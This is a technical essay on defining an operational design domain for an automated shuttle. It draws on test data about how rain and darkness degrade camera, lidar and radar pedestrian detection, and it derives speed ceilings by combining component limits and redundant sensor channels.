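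Rain and mist in the air reduce contrast in another way. Li and colleagues describe it with a formula that goes back to the meteorologist Koschmieder:

I = J × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

Here I is the brightness the camera receives from an object, J is the brightness it would receive in clear air, A is the brightness of the surrounding haze, d is the distance, and β describes how strongly the air weakens light. As βd grows, everything in the image approaches the brightness of the haze. At the shuttle's distances, however, haze from light rain reduces contrast very little. If drizzle limits visibility to 5 km, β is roughly 0.0006 per metre, and an object 26 metres away loses about 1.5% of its contrast. Even at a visibility of 1 km, the loss is under 8%. When a camera on a slow vehicle performs much worse in light rain, the more likely causes are drops on the lens, reflections from the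 road and the loss of daylight under rain clouds. A visibility reading from a weather station would not reflect the first two.

### Lost returns in lidar and weak echoes in radar

Rain weakens each lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In simplified form, the received power is

P(r) ∝ (ρ / r²) × exp(−2αr)

where r is the distance, ρ is the reflectance of the target and α is the loss per metre. With an illustrative α of 0.001 per metre, rain removes about 5% of the signal from an object at 26 metres and 18% at 100 metres. The lidar ignores echoes below a minimum strength, so a small loss can remove points from a dark coat, whose echoes were weak to begin with, and leave a white van untouched. Raindrops also send back echoes of their own, which appear as points in empty air.

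In the rainy scenes of *RESOLVE* (2026), a collection of recordings from roadside sensors, weaker echoes shortened the lidars' detection range, and even a high-resolution lidar could miss targets at close range. Low-resolution lidars degraded more. At night, lidar results were generally more stable than those of camera models. In the Austrian rain facility, a 16-beam lidar's average error in sideways position rose from 1.5 cm on a dry day to 4.6 cm at 25 mm/h and 7.3 cm at 100 mm/h. These errors are small, but they were measured only on cars that the lidar had already detected.

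For radar, the corresponding expression is

P(r) ∝ (σ / r⁴) × exp(−2γr)

where σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the signal it sends back, and γ is the loss in rain. Light rain costs a typical car radar about 2 decibels per kilometre. For a pedestrian 26 metres away, the signal travels 52 metres in total and loses about 2% of its power. Much heavier rain matters more. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which 150 mm/h cut radar range to 45% of normal, and they note that a film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal too.

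Pedestrians are difficult for radar to detect in any weather. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a person's radar cross-section is a hundredth of a car's (an illustrative figure), a person at 32 metres returns the same echo as a car at 100 metres. *RADE-Net* (2026), which describes a radar-only detector, reports low detection performance for pedestrians and cyclists. It attributes this to their small cross-sections, false signals from larger objects nearby, and a shortage of training examples. All the radar models it compared did better in bad weather than in normal weather. Rain and snow do not strengthen radar echoes, so the most likely reason is that the bad-weather scenes were easier in other ways. The same problem affects any benchmark that records each kind of weather in a different place.

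### Pedestrian braking after dark

The most direct evidence about darkness comes from track tests of automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, tested four models at 40 km/h. An adult dummy on a robotic platform crossed in front of each car at walking pace. Each car made five runs per condition, and the night runs were on dry asphalt with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. The drivers released the accelerator after a warning but never braked. AAA recorded each car's collision warnings with a microphone. The results below are for the dummy in standard clothing.

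| Car | Warning distance by day (m) | Warning distance at night (m) | Night runs with no warning | Collisions by day | Collisions at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 17.3–18.4 | 6.9–10.9 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Toyota Camry | 20.0–23.3 | 21.2–23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 17.5–20.0 | 9.0–14.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 23.8–27.1 | 23.9–27.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Darkness roughly halved the warning distance in the Accord and cut it by more than a third in the Malibu, but made almost no difference in the other two cars. The Tesla hit the dummy more often by day than at night. In the daytime runs, it always gave a warning but never applied its emergency brakes. The effect of a given light level therefore depends on the system, and it changes as designs improve. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs.

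In three of the eight night collisions, the car gave no warning, did not brake, and struck the dummy at about 40 km/h. In four others, the warning came less than a second before the projected impact, probably too late for a driver to do much. If these seven collisions count as silent failures, the rate of silent failure, s(c), is 7 in 20 runs, or 35%, across the four cars. The rate is 80% for the Malibu, 60% for the Accord, and zero for the Camry and the Tesla, though five runs per car are too few for precise rates.

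A car can give a collision warning only after it detects something, so it cannot warn about a pedestrian it has missed. Avoiding a silent failure requires a different alert, one that tells the driver perception has become unreliable, and AAA did not list such alerts among its measurements. The three runs without a response are strong evidence that the cars detected the pedestrian very late or not at all, but weaker evidence that they gave no sign of trouble.

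IIHS, the US insurance industry's research body, tested three small SUVs at 40 km/h at a crossing lit to 0, 10 or 20 lux (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The pedestrian dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials, but the rate ranged from 2% for the Subaru Forester to 88% for the Mazda CX-5.

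More light did not always help. With the dummy in black and the headlights on low beam, the Mazda reduced its speed by 30% at 0 lux, 31% at 10 lux and 84% at 20 lux. With the dummy in white, the reduction was about 34% at every light level. Reflective strips make people easier for human drivers to recognise, but the Mazda and the Honda CR-V did not slow down at all for a dummy wearing them, however bright the crossing was. When AAA tested a work outfit of fluorescent, reflective clothing at night, the Accord gave no warning in any of its five runs, while the Malibu did better than with ordinary clothes.

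An ODD that required at least 20 lux would not have protected every pedestrian from the Mazda or the Honda. Clothing would have to be part of the test, because a town cannot control what people wear. Kidd and Spivey filmed the dashboards, but their published results report speed reductions but not alerts, so they show how often braking was inadequate but not how often this happened without an alert.

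### Detection in rain

Water on a camera lens can prevent almost all detection. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes an air jet that clears a vehicle's camera. The researchers tested it with a learned pedestrian detector in December, in rain under dense cloud. They counted a detection as successful if the detector found the person in three consecutive images. The success rate was 100% with a clear lens, 8.3% in rain without the jet, and 41.6% in rain with it. The test was small, and the results table includes neither confidence scores nor alerts, but the jet appears to help a great deal, although the detector still failed more than half the time in rain.

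Engineers cannot tell from a detection rate alone whether the shuttle could stop in time. Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, counts a vehicle as inside its ODD when its braking distance is shorter than the distance at which it detects an obstacle. To apply that rule, engineers need to measure detection distance. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, did so on a test road in Virginia with rain towers. They drove towards a red car and a pedestrian dummy, annotated 1,231 images taken at known distances of up to 250 metres, and ran ten published models on the images without further training.

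For each image, they multiplied the model's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true position of the object. Call the result y. The perception characteristics distance is then

PCD = the largest distance x at which P(y > y₀) > p₀

where y₀ is the quality required and p₀ is how often the model has to reach it. With both set to 0.5, the PCD is the farthest point at which a detection is more likely than not to be good enough. The researchers also averaged the distance over many choices of y₀ and p₀.

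On a rainy night, the average reliable range for detecting the car was 4 metres with the worst of five detectors and 37 metres with the best. The detector with the highest average precision, a standard accuracy measure, reached 22 metres, so a team that chose its detector by the standard benchmark would have lost 15 metres of range. For the pedestrian dummy, five models that outline objects averaged between 6 and 24 metres in clear daylight, all short of the 26 metres the shuttle needs. These models could still be useful, because the averages include very strict settings. Jiang and colleagues recommend looser settings for emergency braking, although these also accept less reliable detections.

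The choice of y₀ and p₀ mattered more in the dark. For one detector, the distance changed smoothly with these settings in daylight, wet or dry, but jumped abruptly on rainy nights, with or without streetlights. A speed limit based on a single setting could therefore be very wrong after a small change in the threshold.

These measurements include the models' confidence, but they do not provide an alarm because the score y requires the object's true position, which is not available to a vehicle on the road. The experiment is also of limited use for light rain. Its main text gives the rain rate as 64 mm/h and its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h, all of which are heavy or violent. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, which created a halo and made it easier to detect.

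### Confidence scores on rainy days

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, recorded a lidar car detector's confidence in ordinary rain on public roads. They trained four copies of the detector and accepted a detection only if the copies' average confidence reached a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on clear days so that, with high statistical confidence, no more than 10% of accepted detections per frame (one complete lidar image) would be wrong on average. A wrong detection might be a box where there is no car or a box in the wrong position.

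With the same cut-off, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% on clear days to 17% in daylight rain, but the typical confidence scores of correct and wrong detections each moved by 0.03 or less. The usual measure of how well scores separate the two groups, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.84 to 0.86. The scores still ranked detections as well as before, but there were more wrong detections to reject, and they were spread differently over the frames. A monitor that checked for a fall in average confidence would probably not have raised an alarm.

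This is some of the clearest evidence that a detector can get worse in rain while its confidence stays steady. However, it concerns false and misplaced detections of cars, not missed pedestrians. The rainy scenes also came from different streets with different traffic, and their labels do not distinguish falling rain from a wet road, so rain may not explain the whole increase in errors.

The amount of data is another limit. Frames from one 20-second recording resemble each other, so Patel and Jung argue that each recording should count only once. Even if no recording contains an error, showing that the error rate is below α requires at least

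n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings, where δ′ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. For δ′ = 0.025, this gives 36 recordings for a limit of 10% and 368 for a limit of 1%. Their test sets contained between 9 and 12 rainy recordings. Counted this way, the data could not settle whether the detector met its limit in rain. The same arithmetic applies to the shuttle: a team that records a few wet afternoons can discover that its detector fails in drizzle, but cannot show that it works.

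### Older tests with sprayed windscreens

An earlier study, AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), recorded warnings in simulated rain. It sprayed a litre of water a minute onto the windscreens of moving cars in daylight, with the wipers on. Over about 1.2 square metres of glass, that is equivalent to rain of 50 mm/h on a parked car. A moving car collects more rain, so the equivalent rate would be lower, but probably still heavy. The cars drove towards a stationary dummy car at 25 and 35 mph, and their radar sensors stayed dry.

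Two of the three cars braked about as well as before. The third, a Toyota RAV4, hit the target in both of its wet runs at 25 mph and in three of four at 35 mph. It had no collisions in dry runs. At 25 mph, its collision warnings came at the usual distance, about 77 feet from the target, but in one run the brakes came on at 24 feet instead of the usual 58. A driver would have had about two seconds' notice, so the braking failed but the detection did not fail silently. Testers should therefore record the warning and the braking separately.

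Lane keeping came closer to failing silently. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 wet runs. According to the motoring site CarPro, AAA's researchers said that some systems may give an alert or switch off in extreme conditions, but that the simulated rain triggered neither. The driver therefore got no notice that a camera function was performing poorly, a problem similar to the late alerts in the US investigation of Tesla. One of the cars had also left its lane in a dry run, so the water did not cause every failure.

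AAA repeated the tests with dirt and insect residue stamped on the glass in front of the cameras. None of the cars hit the target, and lane keeping changed little. This suggests that a dirty lens may do little harm in good daylight, but AAA did not test dirt at dusk.

### From heavy rain to drizzle

The two rain facilities tested rates of 20 mm/h and above, far heavier than a steady drizzle of 1 mm/h. Water in the air probably degrades perception less in drizzle than in heavy rain, because the losses in the formulas above grow with the rain. But water on the lens may degrade it at least as much in drizzle as in heavy rain. Wipers run continuously in heavy rain, as they did in AAA's tests, but in drizzle they may run only once every ten seconds. At 50 km/h, the shuttle then covers about 140 metres between wipes while drops collect. A camera without a wiper may keep the same few drops for minutes,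 since light rain does not wash them away.

Operators of driverless taxis already treat this as a hardware problem. *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles have custom wipers for their sensors and use imaging radar as well as light-based sensors. The shuttle therefore needs separate drizzle tests with the production camera, its actual housing and its normal wiper settings.

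### Darkness and rain together

Darkness and rain could combine in several ways. Drops on the lens scatter light from street lamps and headlights across the image, and the effect is stronger when the rest of the scene is dark. Wet asphalt reflects much of the shuttle's headlight beam forwards, away from the camera, so the road looks darker. It also reflects oncoming lights as long bright streaks. Longer exposures in the dark add blur.

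Testers need runs in dry daytime, wet daytime, dry night and wet night conditions to find out whether rain and darkness together degrade perception more than the sum of their separate effects. The AAA and IIHS night tests took place without rain. Jiang and colleagues had no dry runs at night, so their poor results on rainy nights could come from the darkness, the rain or both. Li and colleagues tested all four conditions with a camera, a radar and a lidar. The table gives the number of outliers, meaning unusually large errors in the sideways position of other cars. The last column adds the separate effects of rain and darkness to the dry daytime figure.

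| Sensor | Dry day | Rain by day (25 mm/h) | Dry night | Rain at night (25 mm/h) | Expected from separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 140 | 173 | 217 | 265 | 250 |
| Radar | 113 | 109 | 102 | 196 | 98 |
| Lidar | 115 | 131 | 127 | 227 | 143 |

For the camera, the separate tests of darkness and rain predicted their combined effect quite well. Radar does not depend on light, yet it produced almost twice as many outliers in rain at night as in rain by day. Lidar shows a similar increase. Something else probably differed between the sessions, such as the wind, the spray or the number of measurements, and it could have affected the camera's figures too.

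Other measures of the same camera data lead to different conclusions. The average error on rainy nights was 8.8 cm, well above the 5.5 cm predicted from the separate effects of rain and night. The spread of the middle half of the errors was 17.1 cm, slightly below the predicted 18.7 cm. The experiment's design suits the question, but the night scenes had good artificial lighting, the targets were cars, and the results include no alerts or confidence scores. The results therefore cannot show how a pedestrian detector performs on a dim street in drizzle.

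Separate pass-or-fail tests for darkness and rain can be misleading even if the two do not interact. Suppose the shuttle detects a pedestrian at 60 metres on a dry day, dusk multiplies that distance by 0.6, and drizzle multiplies it by 0.65 (illustrative figures). The distance is then 36 metres at dusk and 39 metres in drizzle, so the shuttle meets the 26-metre requirement in both tests. In drizzle at dusk, the distance is about 23 metres, and the shuttle cannot stop in time. An ODD that listed "dusk" and "light rain" as separate permitted conditions would allow this combination, because SAE International's definition only requires each variable to meet its own criterion.

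Testers who record distances instead of passes can at least see that the margins are too thin for both conditions at once. They still need runs in the combined condition, since the true distance could be shorter than 23 metres if raindrops and street lamps worsen each other's effects. The shuttle would also meet this combination often. If light rain falls during 8% of operating hours, and half of a sixteen-hour December service day is in twilight or darkness, it would spend an average of nearly 40 minutes a day in both.

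## Deriving the domain from functions and components

Whether a measured detection distance of 28 metres is enough depends on how fast the shuttle drives, how hard it brakes and how accurately it estimates its position. Engineers therefore can't use the distance alone as a limit in the ODD. They have to decide what each part of the system must achieve, find the conditions in which it does so, and combine the results.

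### The five steps

1. List the functions that the intended use needs.
2. Set a performance requirement for each function.
3. Assign one or more components to each function.
4. Find the region of conditions in which each component meets its requirement.
5. Combine the regions.

The list of functions comes from the system's intended use. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, tie the ODD to use cases, which are short descriptions of what the vehicle is supposed to do, and sort the operating conditions each use case involves. FFI's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), which summarises the Swedish research project behind their work, also describes function analysis, in which engineers break the driving task into functions, match each function to an element of the design, and check that no necessary element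 is missing. They then go through ways each function could fail, using prompts such as "omission", "too late" and "value too little". For the shuttle, three functions are enough to show the method: detecting pedestrians, locating the vehicle and braking.

A requirement must be specific enough for a test to show whether the system meets it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends that a perception specification give a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing, and list features that affect detection, such as illumination and clothing. For example, "detects pedestrians reliably" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "detects an adult in dark clothing at 31 metres or more in 99.9% of encounters" (illustrative figures).

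Once a component has a requirement, engineers can record its limits as a contract. FFI proposes contracts for sensors that pair an assumption about conditions with a guarantee of performance. The region of a component is then the set of conditions in which the guarantee holds. If q(c) is the performance of component k in conditions c, and r(c) is the performance its function requires there, the region is

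R_k = { c in OD : q(c) ≥ r(c) }

The requirement varies with c because c includes the vehicle's speed and the grip of the road. A camera can meet its requirement at 30 km/h but miss it at 50 km/h in the same rain.

If the system needs every function, and each function has one component, the regions combine by intersection:

ODD = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R_n

The result depends on how the teams describe their regions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* defines a specification as a set of statements joined by "and", each limiting one attribute. In its example, a system may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, and below 60 km/h. Such a list describes a box, in which the limits on one attribute don't change with the values of the others. The shuttle's region is not a box, because its safe speed depends on light and rain together.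 The paper's grammar also includes "not", so engineers can exclude a corner of the box with a statement such as "not (light rain and dark and faster than 47 km/h)".

Leaving out an attribute is more dangerous because the specification then allows all its values, as in the earlier example of smoke. Suppose the localisation team tested only on dry days and never listed rain as an attribute. The intersection would then be computed as if localisation worked in any rain. To prevent this, all teams can describe their regions with the same list of attributes and exclude any values they have not tested.

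### From detection distance to a speed ceiling

For a vehicle travelling at speed v, with reaction time τ and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

The earlier figure of 26 metres was based on braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road, 4 m/s² is a more cautious assumption. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the shuttle then travels 7 metres before braking and 24 metres while braking, or about 31 metres in total. These figures are illustrative, like all the shuttle's numbers here.

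Suppose the engineers test the camera in light rain after dark, under street lamps, and it detects pedestrians reliably at 28 metres. This is a little better than the 23 metres estimated earlier for drizzle at dusk, but still not enough for 50 km/h. To find the highest speed at which the shuttle can stop within a detection distance D, they solve the formula for v:

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

With D = 28, this gives 13.1 metres per second, or about 47 km/h. The calculation uses Guo's rule, that braking distance must be shorter than detection distance, to find a speed limit instead of checking a single speed.

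A difference of 3 km/h matters because the last few metres of braking remove a lot of speed. If the shuttle drove at 50 km/h and detected a pedestrian at 28 metres, it would still be moving at about 18 km/h when it reached them.

The ceiling is only as good as the figures behind it:

| Assumption | Speed ceiling (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Detection at 28 m, reaction in 0.5 s, braking at 4 m/s² | 47 |
| Detection at 23 m instead | 42 |
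| Reaction in 1 s instead | 41 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² instead | 42 |
| All three changes together | 33 |

Some published calculations use more cautious values. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) tests a robot vehicle at 50 km/h with a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s². It uses the RSS safety model, which allows for the vehicle still accelerating during the reaction time, here at up to 2 m/s². These values give a safe distance of about 40 metres from a stationary object. The study starts from clear weather and dry asphalt, then varies the weather to look for triggering conditions. It assumes that the sensors always reach farther than the safe distance. A derivation of the ODD cannot start from that assumption, because it has to establish where the assumption holds.

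The shuttle's speed ceiling also applies only when the view is clear. If a parked van hides a pedestrian until they are 10 metres away, the shuttle would be limited to about 26 km/h even with a perfect detector. The ODD therefore needs an attribute for parked vehicles and other obstructions close to the lane, or the shuttle has to slow down beside them.

### Intersecting with localisation

The shuttle must also locate itself to within, say, 30 centimetres. Its map-based localisation works well in wide streets. In the old town, tall buildings block satellite signals, so the shuttle relies more on matching kerbs to its map, which takes time and works less well when the kerbs are wet. The bridge has no kerbs or buildings to match. The table gives the highest speed at which each function meets its requirement.

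| Place and conditions | Pedestrian detection | Localisation | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide street, dry day | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Wide street, light rain after dark | 47 km/h | 50 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Old town, dry day | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Old town, light rain after dark | 47 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Bridge, any conditions | 47–50 km/h | None | None |

For each row, the intersection permits the lower of the two speeds. A better camera would raise the permitted speed on wide streets in the rain but not in the old town, where localisation sets the limit. A cheaper camera might lower it in both places.

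If the bridge lies in the middle of the route, excluding it splits the permitted region into two pieces that the shuttle cannot travel between. Each piece is a valid ODD, but the service as planned is impossible. The town would have to change the route, or the engineers would have to add something for localisation to use, such as reflectors along the railings.

Each limit then needs a way to keep the shuttle inside it, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe four. A maximum speed of 50 km/h can be built into the shuttle, so it doesn't have to measure anything during the trip. Staff can check some conditions, such as a forecast of snow, before departure. The map can permanently exclude the bridge. The 47 km/h ceiling is the hardest to enforce, because the shuttle has to measure both light and rain while it drives.

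### Redundant channels

Redundant channels are components that can each perform the same function. One reason to have them is that a single design may not suit all conditions. *On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design* (2025), which presents a mathematical theory for designing systems from parts, notes that a perception system optimised for a clear night may not work well on a foggy day. A system with a component for each condition might work in both.

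In that case the regions combine by union, meaning the function works wherever at least one channel works. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* uses this rule for systems with several configurations. In its example, a network of battery-powered sensors has three power settings, each suited to a different level of radio interference. The network's ODD is the union of the three settings' ODDs, but only because an operator or a controlling program switches between them.

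Suppose the shuttle's engineers add a lidar that also detects pedestrians. If the shuttle brakes whenever *either* sensor reports a person, it misses someone only when both sensors do. The conditions with few enough misses are therefore the union of the two sensors' regions. But a false alarm from either sensor also stops the shuttle, so the conditions with few enough false alarms are at best the intersection. If the shuttle brakes only when *both* sensors report one, the effect is reversed, with fewer false alarms but more misses. To get the union for both misses and false alarms, the shuttle needs a way to determine which sensor is reliable at each moment.

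*Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Schirmer and Durak, 2026) describes a selector of this kind for drones and air taxis, designed at the German Aerospace Center. Each sensor or learned model has its own ODD, a set of constraints that must all be true. At each step, the selector works out which states the aircraft could reach next and switches on enough sensors to cover all of them. It then passes on the output of one sensor whose ODD the current state satisfies, rather than blending several outputs as sensor fusion does.

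Their example has two altimeters with these limits:

| Altimeter | Altitude | Speed | Battery charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0–30 m | up to 15 m/s | above 40% |
| GPS | 15–1,000 m | up to 10 m/s | above 20% |

The walkthrough considers only altitude, where the two ranges together cover everything from the ground to 1,000 metres. When all the limits are included, the union has gaps. An aircraft landing with 30% of its charge left would lose its last valid altimeter 15 metres above the ground. At 10 metres, it is too low for the GPS altimeter and has too little charge for the lidar. Engineers therefore have to take the union of whole regions, not of each attribute's ranges separately.

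Torens and colleagues point out that this approach lets a developer certify a new learned model for its own ODD and add it to the selector without retraining or recertifying the existing ones. But they assume that sensors switch on instantly, and they have not yet tested the selector in flight.

### A fault the selector cannot detect

The selector guarantees that the chosen sensor's ODD is satisfied, but not that the sensor is working. It also needs an altitude reading to choose an altimeter. If that reading came from a lidar stuck at 20 metres, the selector could keep choosing the lidar at a true altitude of 200 metres.

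The same problem on the shuttle shows how an undetected fault breaks the union. Suppose, with new illustrative limits, that the camera meets its requirement in light of at least 10 lux, and the lidar meets it when rain is below 2 mm/h:

| | Rain below 2 mm/h | Rain of 2 mm/h or more |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 lux | Camera and lidar | Camera only |
| Below 10 lux | Lidar only | Neither |

A selector uses the camera when a light meter reads at least 10 lux, and the lidar otherwise. With both sensors working, the shuttle can operate in three of the four combinations.

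Suppose a bump in the road turns the camera by 2 degrees on its mount. Its images stay sharp and its detection confidence stays high, but objects 30 metres away appear about a metre to one side. A pedestrian at the edge of the lane appears to be on the pavement, so the shuttle does not brake. In daylight the selector keeps choosing the camera, even in dry conditions, when the lidar locates the pedestrian correctly. The undetected fault leaves the shuttle safe only when it is dry and dark, whereas a shuttle with only a lidar would be safe in dry conditions both in daylight and in the dark.

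If the shuttle detects the fault, it can stop using the camera and recover the dry daytime region. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes a similar design in which the vehicle adjusts a stored version of its ODD to match its current capabilities. The adjustment can be only as accurate as the vehicle's fault detection.

*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) documents a bad selection rule in Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot gave priority to the camera and ignored all vehicles ahead when the camera model's confidence was below 50%. In one simulated crash, the radar correctly located the car ahead, but the camera model detected it with a confidence of 49.9%, so Openpilot discarded the radar reading. When the researchers replayed the scene using the radar data, there was no collision.

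Faults can also affect both channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate sensing channels that could each support safe driving alone. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p². With p = 1%, that is one encounter in 10,000. But if a tenth of the camera's failures have a cause that also disables the lidar, both fail in at least one encounter in 1,000.

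*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other shared causes, including software delays, which can corrupt data before the system combines it, and calibration errors like the turned camera, where each sensor still appears healthy. Radar is a better sensor to pair with a camera in low sun, because the sun does not affect its range measurements. Engineers therefore have to establish for each condition whether two channels are redundant. The ESPLANADE project studied how to divide safety requirements between sensors that overlap only in part, but FFI reports that the project did not find a complete solution.

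### Starting from the use or from the ODD

Practitioners do not all start from the same point when they define an operational design domain. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving. Seven worked for two suppliers to carmakers, four for carmakers, and the others for a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

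One practitioner, interviewee F, derives the ODD from use cases. F's team defines a use case, looks for the context in which it would really happen, and then defines the ODD by analysing the surroundings and the vehicle's internal conditions in that context. Interviewee K instead starts from an initial ODD and selects the most relevant use cases that fit it. As K's team learns what the system can do, it widens the ODD and adds use cases, adjusting both "back and forth" until they match.

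Under F, the shuttle's design team would start with the timetable and look for components that can handle a wet December evening. Under K, the team might start with dry daylight and add evenings once tests supported it. The five steps work for both. Under F, the conditions stay fixed and the components change, and the reverse is true under K. A team using F may discover late that no suitable component exists, while one using K may end up with an ODD that covers too little of the timetable.

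The interviewees also reported that ODDs tend to be over-cautious. Developers who do not know the right context start with a very strict ODD and expand it in small steps, only after proving each one safe, which can make development and testing unnecessarily long. The extra time is reasonable if the restrictions address the conditions that cause failures. But a shuttle limited to 30 km/h in dry weather can still fail to detect a pedestrian in front of a low sun, because neither limit reduces glare.

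More seriously, Heyn and colleagues report that function developers are often absent when others define the context. They found that this makes it hard for developers to produce an ODD that fits, and that developers often misinterpret or question the context they receive. Assumptions also go undocumented, and developers who discover a change in the context often have no way to check whether it is acceptable. On the shuttle, the engineer who trained the detector may know that it misses dark coats in drizzle, while someone in another department writes "light rain permitted". Step 4 of the procedure depends on what the first engineer knows.

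The study is small, and most of the interviews took place at one supplier. A focus group of four interviewees confirmed the themes by simple majority. The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but it cannot show how common they are across the industry.

Engineers can also improve a weak component instead of shrinking the ODD. In another interview study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one participant described collecting more training samples from conditions such as night or snow when a model performed poorly there. Training on these samples changes the component's region, so engineers have to repeat step 4 and intersect again.

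### Allocation in aviation

Aviation engineers work from the top down. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an aircraft's operational domain as a specification of all foreseeable conditions in which it is expected to fulfil its missions. This is closer to the shuttle's target operational domain than to the set of everything that can occur. Engineers allocate all or part of the domain to each layer of the design, and each layer's share is its ODD. The lowest layers are the machine-learning constituent and the model itself. The constituent includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

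One example is a learned function used during take-off. The constituent's ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because the developers have too little data from airports below sea level, they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The constituent's ODD still includes the 1,300 feet below sea level, so the constituent has to keep inputs from that range away from the model. An alternative function can take over there.

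In the bottom-up procedure, the same gap would reduce the ODD, because intersection removes any condition that a component cannot handle. Allocation instead keeps the condition in the requirements and makes someone responsible for it. For the shuttle, "light rain after dark" would remain an open item until the engineers found a component for it or the town agreed to suspend the service.

Allocation can still start from a domain that is too narrow or omits an attribute. A specification written without heavy cargo aircraft in mind is too narrow, because they often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. In the same example, the engineers specify only speed and altitude, but warmer air changes the relation between speed and Mach number. The model then receives an input that is inside its ODD but wrong for the situation. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may be unable to detect such inputs,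 since any attribute that could reveal them would already have been in the specification.

Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, applied the aviation process to a ground-based system that detects intruding drones by camera. They first described the ODD of the whole system in everyday terms, and then translated it into properties of images for the learned component:

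| System ODD | ODD of the learned component |
|---|---|
| Drones between 0.5 and 1 metre in size | Objects covering 20 to 400 square pixels |
| Sunny to slightly cloudy | Average image brightness within a set range |
| Urban, suburban or rural backgrounds | Limits on how fine the detail in the image is |

The translation lets developers check a data set against the ODD. Belcaid and colleagues found, for instance, that 70% of the objects in their original images were in a narrow area near the centre, although the ODD called for objects anywhere in the image. They created new images to correct this. They describe the process as iterative, because the model's design can lead to changes in the ODD.

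An image property can be a poor proxy for the condition it represents. The system's ODD covers 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. but requires sunny or slightly cloudy light, so it excludes a December evening within those hours. A camera that raises its gain could still produce an image with acceptable average brightness that evening, and the component's ODD would then include the scene. The shuttle's engineers would face the same problem if they translated "detect an adult at 28 metres" into "detect a figure about 27 pixels wide". A pedestrian has the same width in pixels at noon and at dusk, so they would also have to specify contrast and noise.

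### Do separate limits add up?

One partly correct objection to the whole procedure is that limits measured separately for each component do not add up to a limit for the system.

Small shortfalls in several components can together cause a collision. Suppose the 28 metres, 0.5 seconds and 4 m/s² were averages, and one evening each is 10% worse: the camera detects a pedestrian at 25.2 metres, the reaction takes 0.55 seconds, and the braking deceleration is 3.6 m/s². None would stand out in a component test, but a shuttle travelling at its 47 km/h ceiling would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. Requirements therefore need to use values that each component nearly always achieves, or include a margin for several shortfalls at once.

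Components can also interact in ways that separate tests do not cover. In another simulated case from the Openpilot research, the radar had an almost correct reading of the car ahead. But the camera's estimate was off and happened to match the radar's reading of a vehicle in the next lane, so the system followed that vehicle instead. The error arose in the step that matched the two sensors' outputs, so testing the radar alone would not have revealed it.

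The form of a component's error matters too. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates a car's expected collisions from errors in its perception system. The car starts braking when the estimated distance to an object falls below a threshold, which is set somewhat longer than the braking distance. While it crosses this buffer of length r, it receives

k = ⌊ r × f / v ⌋

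distance estimates, where f is the number of estimates per second and the brackets mean rounding down. At 47 km/h, with a 7-metre buffer and ten estimates per second, the shuttle would get five. If each had an independent 10% chance of missing the pedestrian, all five would miss once in 100,000 encounters. If the misses always occurred together, it would be once in ten. The same component figure is compatible with risks that differ by a factor of 10,000.

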